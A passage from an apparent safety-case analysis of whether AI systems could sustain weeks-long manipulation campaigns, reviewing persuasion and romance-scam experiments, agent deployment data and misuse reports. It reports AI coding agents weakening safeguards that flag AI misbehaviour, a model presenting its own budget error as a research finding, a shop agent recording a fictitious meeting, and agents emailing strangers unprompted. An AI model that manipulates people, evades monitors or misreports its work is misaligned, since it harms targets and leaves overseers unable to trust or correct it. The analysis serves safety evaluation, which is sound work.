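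Other experiments support this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people in the UK for about seven minutes about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, these conversations raised the share who signed, using their name and email address, by 19.7 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

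A signature or 21 pence is a small thing to give, and people may be much harder to persuade on things they care about. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that a few conversations probably won't change strongly held views, so evaluators may need studies that span many interactions.

### A week with a false friend

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes a simulated romance scam, the experiment that most resembles a real campaign. For seven days, 22 people, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours of training. The researchers gave both partners a seven-day agenda adapted from real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations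 platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The AI got 46% of participants (about ten people) to do it, and the human partners got 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more.

The comparison between the AI and the human partners is shaky. The humans had far less practice than real scammers. They also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may explain part of the gap. The sample is also tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for the AI's 46% runs from about 24% to 68%.

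But an inability claim doesn't depend on the human partners' score. The example pass mark is a success rate below 0.1%, and the bottom of that interval is more than 200 times as high, so no developer could have claimed that this agent was unable to talk someone into installing an app over a week.

The agent managed this despite a rather poor memory. Each morning, its harness gave it a summary of every earlier day, the last 20 messages and that day's agenda. It still forgot a participant's name and reintroduced itself. It apologised for being forgetful, and people readily accepted the excuse. A comparable mistake in software might have ended the run.

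Seven days at 15 minutes a day is 105 minutes of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes on software, so under the constant-hazard model it would complete 105 minutes about 29% of the time. But Gressel and colleagues report that the agent generally stayed in character all week. Perhaps mistakes matter less in conversation than in programming, or perhaps the daily agenda turned one long task into seven short ones. Either way, the software horizon would have understated the agent's ability to do this job.

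The experiment was still easier than a real campaign. It lasted half the two-week minimum, and the researchers had asked participants to keep talking, so the agent didn't have to hold the attention of someone free to leave. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending money.

### Attachment over a month

Longer trials have studied companionship rather than attempts to get something out of the person. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. Only some participants had a version that could draw on their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation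 and came back a month later.

The warmer versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the colder ones. They also increased people's wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points. A single conversation with a warm version did not increase that wish a month later. As the weeks went by, people found the warm versions less engaging but grew sadder at parting.

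Giving the AI access to past conversations mostly had no detectable effect on how attached participants became. They did notice the difference, rating the AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Even without access, people felt that the warm versions were more tailored to them than the cold ones.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had no memory of earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and a third received a fixed profile based on a questionnaire. People's sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

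OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The trial compared text with two styles of voice, and personal conversations with other kinds. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used the companion app Replika with a group who did not use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned for the second survey.

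These trials can show whether people grow attached to a chatbot over weeks, but not whether a chatbot could exploit that attachment, because the AI never had a hidden aim or asked for anything. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations, comes closer to testing this. Each participant discussed one fixed topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks, and other researchers can use the data to track how views shift from week to week.

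### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In late November 2026, a much larger experiment tested a chatbot with a hidden aim over a long period. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them, with 632 people, had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

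Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Much of the difference came from a lack of opportunity. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect building up.

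Compared with the control group, people were also more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The software repeated the same instruction in every conversation, so the chatbot could not lose its goal. But it had no plan, as it wasn't told to find out what mattered to the person, build on earlier exchanges or lead up to a later request. The result suggests that a constant goal achieves little without a plan. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about many copies of a model nudging people the same way without coordinating.

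The study is less helpful to a developer who relies on premise 1. On this issue, one conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hints, so a manipulator who could get the target into a proper discussion would have little reason to spend weeks dropping hints. Velez and colleagues stress that a chatbot can't force its users into such a discussion. But a scammer who has already befriended someone can raise any subject and return to it the next day. Velez and colleagues also note that their instruction was deliberately mild and that participants knew they might encounter persuasive material.

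### How long changed beliefs last

Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 might shrink with time. They had planned a follow-up four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

Other follow-ups indicate how fast such effects fade. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media positively and measured opinions again three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up with people in the UK a month after they discussed politics with GPT-4o. In the longest follow-up, from the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026.

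| Source | Subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | UK politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Charitable giving | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

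Averaged over amateurs and experts, the human persuaders' effect on opinions faded at least as much, from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at similar rates, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month and 0.05 after ten months. The effect after a month would still be four times as large as the effect of hidden persuasion at the end of the eight weeks. This comparison is only a rough guide because the experiments had different topics and participants.

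Two smaller studies fit the same pattern. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects that persisted for 14 to 16 days, though in only 47 people. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook at correcting false beliefs. The tutor did better at first, but much of its lead was gone two months later.

Whether fading matters depends on what the manipulator wants. Someone who wants a bank transfer needs the victim to believe the story only until the money has gone, but someone who wants a research team to keep ignoring its safety rules needs the new attitude to last, and would have to renew it. This need for renewal gives premise 1 some support for slow harms. It supports premise 2 less, because a calendar reminder is enough to start another conversation.

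### Who supplies the continuity

There is fairly strong evidence that people, including the target, can supply the continuity an AI lacks. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew whether or not the AI could remember earlier conversations, presumably because the person remembered them. Romance scammers spend the first weeks making the target fond of them, and judging by these results, an AI needs little memory to do the same.

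A criminal organisation can supply even more. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, many of whom had been trafficked. Junior staff, who make up 87% of the workforce, find victims and build trust by following detailed playbooks. Several may work on the same victim. Once the victim trusts them, they always hand over to a senior specialist, who extracts the money. Some operators paste the whole chat history into ChatGPT and ask it to draft the next reply.

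In that arrangement, the playbook contains the plan, the chat log serves as the memory, and a manager decides when to ask for money. The AI only has to stay coherent for one message at a time, so Premise 2 is false for this kind of attacker.

Stored notes are a third source of continuity. The experiments suggest that they add little to how close people feel to an AI, but manipulators need them to keep a false story consistent, such as an invented job, family and reason for never meeting. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor *Tailored to you* tested whether notes help with that.

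A developer could reply that making friends is easier than getting one particular person to make a sacrifice. That takes a plan, because the manipulator has to work out what stands in the way, deal with it in the right order and choose when to ask. The scammers' own practice seems to support this. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they keep the last stage for their most skilled people because it requires improvising and reading the victim's emotions carefully, and a mistake could waste weeks of work.

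The petition experiments also give the reply some support. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far the AI changed people's attitudes and how many signed (r = 0.05). The arguments that changed the most minds were among the least effective at producing signatures. So a system that is good at getting people to agree with it or grow fond of it may still be bad at getting them to act.

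But a campaign can need a plan without needing an AI that can devise one and keep to it. Gressel and colleagues prepared their agenda in advance, and each morning the harness gave the agent its part for that day. A fraudster could write one script and use it on thousands of people. The reply is strongest for a misaligned system inside a company, which has no human accomplice and faces a situation that no existing script fits. Even then, the system could write its own script on the first day and save it in a file, though none of these studies tested whether an AI could do that well.

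An experiment could test premise 2 fairly cheaply. One group of participants would talk to an agent with a prepared agenda, another to an agent that has only the final goal and its own notes, and a third to an agent that has the goal but starts each day with no memory. If the third agent did as well as the others, that would be strong evidence against premise 2. Detecting a difference as large as the one between 46% and 18% would require about 40 people in each group. Paying 120 people $20 an hour for 15 minutes a day over two weeks would cost $8,400. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require nearly ten times as many people.

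### What a direct test would cost

That experiment would show where the coherence comes from. Showing that a system can't run a campaign requires far more testing. Meeting the 0.1% pass mark with 99% confidence takes 4,603 completed campaigns with no successes. One success would raise the number to about 6,600, and two to about 8,400.

The table uses the $20 an hour that participants received in *Tailored to you*. It covers only payments to people who finish.

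| Campaign | Hours per person | Payment per person | Payment for 4,603 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for two weeks | 3.5 | $70 | $322,000 |
| 15 minutes a day for six weeks | 10.5 | $210 | $967,000 |
| 2 hours a day for six weeks | 84 | $1,680 | $7.7 million |

Some researchers have paid participants less. OpenAI and MIT gave each person $100, and Velez and colleagues paid $4 for each week in which a participant had at least ten conversations, plus small sums for surveys.

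Some participants drop out, however. About 11% left the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 19% of those in the basic income experiment did not complete the final survey, and 31% of enrollees withdrew from the scam experiment. At those rates, the developer would have to start with between 5,200 and 6,700 people. Recruiting that many could also be difficult. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and 2,566 completed the final survey.

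One set of 4,603 campaigns would also cover only one kind of manipulation in one population. Google DeepMind's results in finance did not predict its results in health, and results in the UK did not predict those in India. Repeating the six-week test for three subjects in three countries would take about 41,000 people and cost $8.7 million in payments. A large developer could afford that once, but perhaps not for every new model. The time these studies take is also a problem. Velez and colleagues published about five months after they began enrolling people, and at the current pace measured by METR, the best time horizon grows 2.7-fold in that time.

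Smaller trials can support weaker claims. If the AI never succeeded in a trial completed by about 1,800 people, as many as in the one by Kirk and colleagues, the developer could say with 99% confidence that the success rate was below 0.26%. With 459 people, the limit would be 1%.

These figures assume that nobody would do what the AI asks without being manipulated. That is reasonable for handing over a password, but not for installing an app. If 1% of people would install the app anyway, the developer would need a control group to measure how many installations the AI had caused. Showing with 99% confidence that the AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the installation rate would take about 107,000 people in each group, even if both groups installed the app at the same rate. The test is therefore practical only for acts that people never do without being manipulated, and those tend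 to be acts that an ethics board would not allow.

### What an ethics board would allow

Gressel and colleagues had to accept many restrictions even though their study involved only 22 people and a harmless app. They screened participants for distress, banned links and media, set up keyword alerts and had staff check the conversations twice a day. They limited the experiment to seven days to reduce emotional attachment, then told participants the truth and offered to delete their data. Nobody came to harm, but one participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

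The same precautions would take a lot of staff time in a full-scale test. Checking 4,603 people twice a day for six weeks would mean about 387,000 checks. At five minutes each, that is roughly 32,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 people.

More staff would not solve the problem of consent. If researchers warn participants that an AI may try to manipulate them, the participants will be on their guard, and the AI may look weaker than it is. Without a warning, researchers have to deceive thousands of people for weeks. Velez and colleagues chose to disclose the possibility of persuasion, while Gressel and colleagues obtained approval for deception on the grounds that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging. That argument would be hard to make for a campaign designed to make people act against their own interests.

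For ethical reasons, studies usually replace the harmful act with a harmless one. If the AI failed at the harmless version, that would be good evidence that it couldn't manage the harmful one, since a system that can't get anyone to install an app is unlikely to get them to send their savings. But the AI succeeded with about ten of 22 people, which leaves open whether it could manage the harmful version. Ethical experiments can therefore refute an inability claim about small requests, but they provide little evidence about large ones. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test higher-stakes situations ethically, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, and that it plans to study how agentic capabilities affect manipulation.

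### Simulated targets

A developer could avoid the ethical problems by having one AI try to manipulate another that plays a person. The developer could run 4,603 simulated campaigns, paying only for the computing, and repeat them for every new model.

Simulated people don't change their minds as real people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded how people's views changed after they read comments from an online debating forum, then asked six language models to predict the changes. The simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. When the simulation ran for several rounds, these views became less realistic, even though they had started from real data.

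Both faults are serious for an inability claim. The claim has to rule out the rare person who is persuaded completely, and a simulation that replaces large changes with small ones is likely to miss that person. The drift would also have far more time to build up over six weeks of daily conversations than over a few rounds.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) is more careful because it compares a purpose-built simulator with real people in persuasive conversations, but those conversations lasted at most ten minutes. Even a simulator that matched people perfectly over ten minutes would have to be checked separately against people who had known the manipulator for weeks, which requires the kind of long human trial that the simulation was supposed to replace.

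The manipulator may behave differently with a simulated target too. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often in artificially generated conversations than with real people. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios that involved no people, including bargaining, sales and committee work. The models' rankings by how often they manipulated were almost unrelated across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. A low score in one simulated setting is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in another, and even weaker evidence about how it will behave with real people.

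Simulated targets are better suited to testing the AI's own consistency. A developer could check whether, over 42 simulated days, the agent keeps its invented biography consistent, remembers what the target has said and makes its request at the planned time. A program can score most of this from the transcript, even if no one knows whether the agent would have convinced a real person. Premise 3 is about coherence in conversation, which such a test would measure more directly than software tasks do.

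## What deployed systems show

Researchers chose the task in almost every experiment so far, but companies also keep records of what happens when their staff give agents real work, and some agents have dealt with the public for weeks or months. The work records help check the software horizons behind premise 3. The public deployments are more relevant to premise 2 because they show who keeps a long task on track.

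### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents finish tasks for the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

A September OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the original method. An AI classifier searches the researchers' sessions for evidence that the agent succeeded or failed. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. The November comparison uses an updated version of this method. Because the task lengths are estimates, some tasks may be in the wrong group.

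A more serious problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. Success rates also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% when writing the code that runs finished models.

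Suppose researchers began by delegating only that second kind of work, then switched 39% of their requests to monitoring. The average success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that extreme is unlikely, but OpenAI found in September that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring than in January.

The bias can also hide progress. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rises. OpenAI observed that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, so both effects probably occur, and the published figures don't show which is larger. Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds another bias because it favours work with a clear result, which many conversations in a manipulation campaign would not have.

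Success rates also depend on whether the AI works unaided. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it. The lower rate is relevant to a misaligned system acting alone, and the higher rate to a human fraudster who can step in whenever the AI goes wrong.

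OpenAI also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which seems to explain how this claim fits with a 35% success rate at four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. One person can evidently keep track of several long jobs, and a fraudster could supervise several campaigns in the same way.

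### Code changes at Google

Google reported a similar reliance on people in October 2026. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

The 88% is a share of code changes, so it can't give a time horizon by itself. A one-line correction and a week's redesign may each count as one change. The figure also depends on engineers' habits, since some will steer an agent that would have managed alone, and others will leave it alone only on trivial edits. The figure is good evidence that Google's engineers were still closely involved, but weaker evidence of how long an agent could have continued without them.

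*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google demonstration in which engineers left the model running unattended for 11 hours on Google's own software for building agents. It had to find causes of slowness that spanned many files. The engineers released two of its optimisations and rejected four others in review. One of the released optimisations cut the preparation time for long sessions by about 40%.

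The agent stayed on one goal all night, so it did not lack coherence in the simplest sense. The reviewers supplied the judgement about which results were worth keeping. A rejected optimisation costs a software team a few minutes, whereas a manipulator has no reviewer unless it checks its own drafts, and a bad message that reaches the target may end the campaign. (Eleven hours is also how long the agent ran, and a person might have needed much more or less time for the same work.)

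### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular work, which includes planning research and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

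In November, Hong and colleagues tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), including the two that led Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. None met the employee standard. A score of 65% still fails this test, because someone has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

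GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that is especially relevant to manipulation. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A manipulator that made the same kind of mistake might ask for too much too soon, get no reply, and attribute the silence to the target's shyness instead of its own request.

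Staff chose these tasks because people at Epoch AI regularly do them, which avoids the bias that arises when researchers delegate what they expect to work. But Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If they remove tasks once a model can do them, the average score will understate progress.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses freelance projects instead, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5, with a better harness, later passed on 15.8%. Many of the projects involve architecture, video or audio, so the low pass rates are a poor guide to what a system can do with text messages. The sixfold rise is harder to dismiss, although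 part of it came from the better harness.

### Naam's critique and the replies to it

The writer Ramez Naam has used the companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates the horizon METR's tests would show for a given model by converting its score on Epoch AI's combined index into a task length. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon is 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's.

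He puts the benchmark-based 80% horizon for the leading models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate of the real horizon for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

Naam attributes the gap to how people build benchmarks. A computer has to be able to score the answers, so designers choose clear-cut tasks and leave out much of the messiness of real work. METR's own results partly support him, since models did worse on the tasks that required judgement.

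One of the three objections he records is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. The conversion surely adds error, but it would have to be off by a factor of about 30 to remove the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures of the same quality. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that some of the underlying ratings come from Claude itself. A time horizon can't be derived from this figure, so the objection remains open.

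The third objection, which may matter most, is that people sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could do with the information or access available. If a quarter of delegated tasks were like that, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Its 50% horizon would shrink much less. A comparison at 80% is therefore very sensitive to impossible tasks, which benchmark designers try to remove.

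Judging by OpenAI's figures, the gap also seems to depend on the chosen success rate. Under the constant-hazard model, a 46% success rate at two to four hours should fall to about 21% at four to eight hours, but OpenAI reported 35%. A logistic curve through the middle of each group gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is fairly close to Naam's 12 minutes. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times that 50% horizon, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

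The same curve gives a 26% chance of success on a 10.5-hour task and 8% on an 84-hour one. Two points are very little to extrapolate from, and real delegated tasks longer than a working week may be quite different. But Naam's critique is about high reliability, and a developer who cites it to show that a system can't run a campaign needs evidence that success is extremely rare. OpenAI's data provide no such evidence.

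### The shelf life from three hours

Three hours is a reasonable starting point for a 50% horizon in real work, because under the constant-hazard model OpenAI's October figures imply 2.5 hours from the shorter tasks and 3.7 from the longer ones. The table shows the shelf-life formula's results for a three-hour start, counting from October 2026, alongside the earlier results from METR's 27 hours.

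The final column uses a slower pace. The half-life implied by OpenAI's figures grew about 1.9-fold between March and October, or one doubling every 7.5 months. (Fitting logistic curves to the two months gives a doubling about every five months.) If researchers were delegating harder work by October, the agents improved faster than the 7.5-month estimate implies.

| Required horizon | From 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | From 3 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | From 3 hours, doubling every 7.5 months |
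|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 hours | Passed about 5 months ago | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| 84 hours | 6 months | 17 months | 36 months |
| 160 hours | 9 months | 21 months | 43 months |

A starting point nine times lower adds only 11.4 months at METR's pace. Halving the pace of improvement adds more than that for the longer campaigns, so a developer relying on real-work data should care more about the pace than the starting point. Changes in delegation also distort estimates of the pace more than estimates of the starting point.

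These dates again mark when the chance of success reaches 50%. Even under the constant-hazard model, a system with a three-hour half-life would complete a 10.5-hour campaign about 9% of the time, so it already fails the example pass mark of 0.1%. At METR's pace, the claim would hold for about five months with the 84-hour campaign and nine months with the 160-hour one.

### Personal agents

OpenAI and Meta now offer the public agents that work over long periods. OpenAI launched its agent, Dots, in September 2026 and opened it to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases without a prompt, through whatever accounts the user has connected. Meta's agent is Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,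 said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

The harness supplies most of the continuity in such a product, since it has to start the model and connect it to the user's accounts. An email account works well as memory for a manipulation campaign because it holds every message and reply in order, with dates. An agent with access to one could retain nothing from a conversation and still reread it before writing the next message.

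The user normally supplies the purpose. The sign-up figures measure how many people have such an agent, not how long one can pursue a goal without correction. Still, at that scale, if one agent in a million began to manipulate someone each month, there would be about ten new cases a month.

These products could also make premise 5 false, because a model whose developer assessed it when it could only answer questions may now have memory, an inbox and the ability to start conversations.

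### A shop and a village

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt to put an agent in charge of a task involving real people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month with Andon Labs, which provided the physical labour. Customers messaged the agent on Slack. The agent kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window.

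The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the agent into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic, so a staff discount made little sense, the agent announced a plan to end discounts but was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened.

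Andon Labs' staff, the notes and the customers all helped keep this business going. The agent's own plans were the weak part, which is consistent with a coherence limit in early 2025 models. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used newer models, a customer database and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then rarely had a week at a loss, although customers could still talk the agent into bad deals. Because the models and the harness changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

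In April 2025, AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit AI Digest, gave several models their own computers and a shared group chat, and asked them to raise money for charity. They worked for a few hours a day and raised about $2,000 in a month. They later organised an event in a San Francisco park that about two dozen people attended.

The organisers set the goals and the timetable, while the group chat and the agents' notes carried information from day to day. Human visitors to the chat also helped in the early weeks. The notes could preserve mistakes, and at one point the agents made plans around a contact list that did not exist. The Village shows that an agent can return to the same project for weeks if someone starts it up every day, but not that it would choose such a project or keep its true purpose hidden.

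In December 2025, the agents also sent unsolicited thank-you emails to strangers after the organisers asked them to perform acts of kindness. One recipient, the programmer Rob Pike, complained angrily in public, and the organisers told the agents to stop. The emails fell far short of manipulation, but the agents had found the addresses and started the conversations themselves.

### Influence operations and fraud

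Criminals and propagandists already use AI in long campaigns. Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operators seemed to care more about steady engagement over time.

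Clients set the political aims of this operation. The operators' software kept each fake person consistent over time by recording their character and history in structured files, so Claude could make its next decision from only the relevant file and the latest posts. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a sustained influence campaign, and it was possible with the models of early 2025.

Fraudsters have mostly kept control of their scams themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram chatbot, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that helped people run romance scams. A scammer could upload a victim's picture or message and get a suggested reply. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a job scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to translate and write messages. They contacted victims, built up their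 enthusiasm, and then asked for money. In both cases the scammer kept track of the victim and decided what to do next, much as in the organisations whose former workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

A cyberattack comes closer to autonomy. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers' harness divided the work into smaller tasks and kept track of progress between sessions. The case shows that human operators can set the goal, make a few decisions, and leave most of the other work to a model and its harness. It shows little about winning someone's trust, because the targets were computer systems.

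None of these cases fits premise 2, because people or their software supplied the continuity in each.

### Why nobody has reported an autonomous campaign

There is no publicly known case of an AI system devising a manipulation campaign for its own ends and running it for weeks. This is some evidence for a coherence limit on systems acting alone. If AI systems often attempted such campaigns and could run them easily, someone would probably have caught one.

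The absence of known campaigns is weak evidence unless such campaigns are easy to discover. If each one had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, about 30 could take place before the chance of hearing of none fell to 5%. If the chance of discovery were one in a hundred, about 300 could.

A manipulation campaign would probably go undiscovered. Each message in a slow campaign can look harmless, and a successfully manipulated person may never realise what happened. AI companies can search for abuse of their own services, but they can't see what people do with published model weights on private computers.

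A controversial experiment on Reddit shows that people may not notice a long-running AI persuasion effort. For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich spent four months posting AI-written comments under invented identities in a forum where members invite others to challenge their opinions. Nobody had told the members that AI wrote some of the replies. According to the researchers, no member raised the concern that the comments were AI-written, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The experiment went undiscovered for much longer than two weeks, but it was not an autonomous campaign because researchers reviewed each comment before it appeared.

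Monitoring inside a company should make discovery more likely, as long as the monitoring stays in place. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported an incident in October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A developer who cites a clean monitoring record should also be able to show that the monitored system could not have changed the monitor.

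The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of discovery when judging ability from the public record, and that record may contain very few serious attempts. Fraudsters have little reason to hand an AI the whole campaign when a person can improve the most valuable step, asking for the money. Most ordinary users never ask an agent to manipulate anyone. A misaligned system would need both a goal that weeks of manipulation could serve and access to suitable people.

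Safeguards could also explain the record. Models refuse many harmful requests, and companies close accounts they catch breaking the rules. These measures may well prevent campaigns, but a developer should count them in the safety case's section on safeguards. Also treating their success as evidence of inability would count the same evidence twice, and the claim of inability would fail if someone removed the safeguards.

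The public record is also always somewhat out of date, because companies need time to find an operation, investigate it and publish a report. If that takes six months, the best time horizon grows about 3.2-fold in the meantime at the pace METR currently measures. Most of the operations described here used models from 2025, when no model in METR's tests had yet reached a horizon of 12 hours.

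## What developers and regulators now commit to

Someone has to recheck a coherence-limit argument before better models invalidate it. Leading AI developers publish frameworks describing when they test for severe risks, and the European Union, California and New York have added their own requirements. Whether these frameworks and requirements would keep the argument up to date depends on whether a company assesses manipulation, whether any of its tests last longer than one conversation, and what requires it to reassess a model.

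### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

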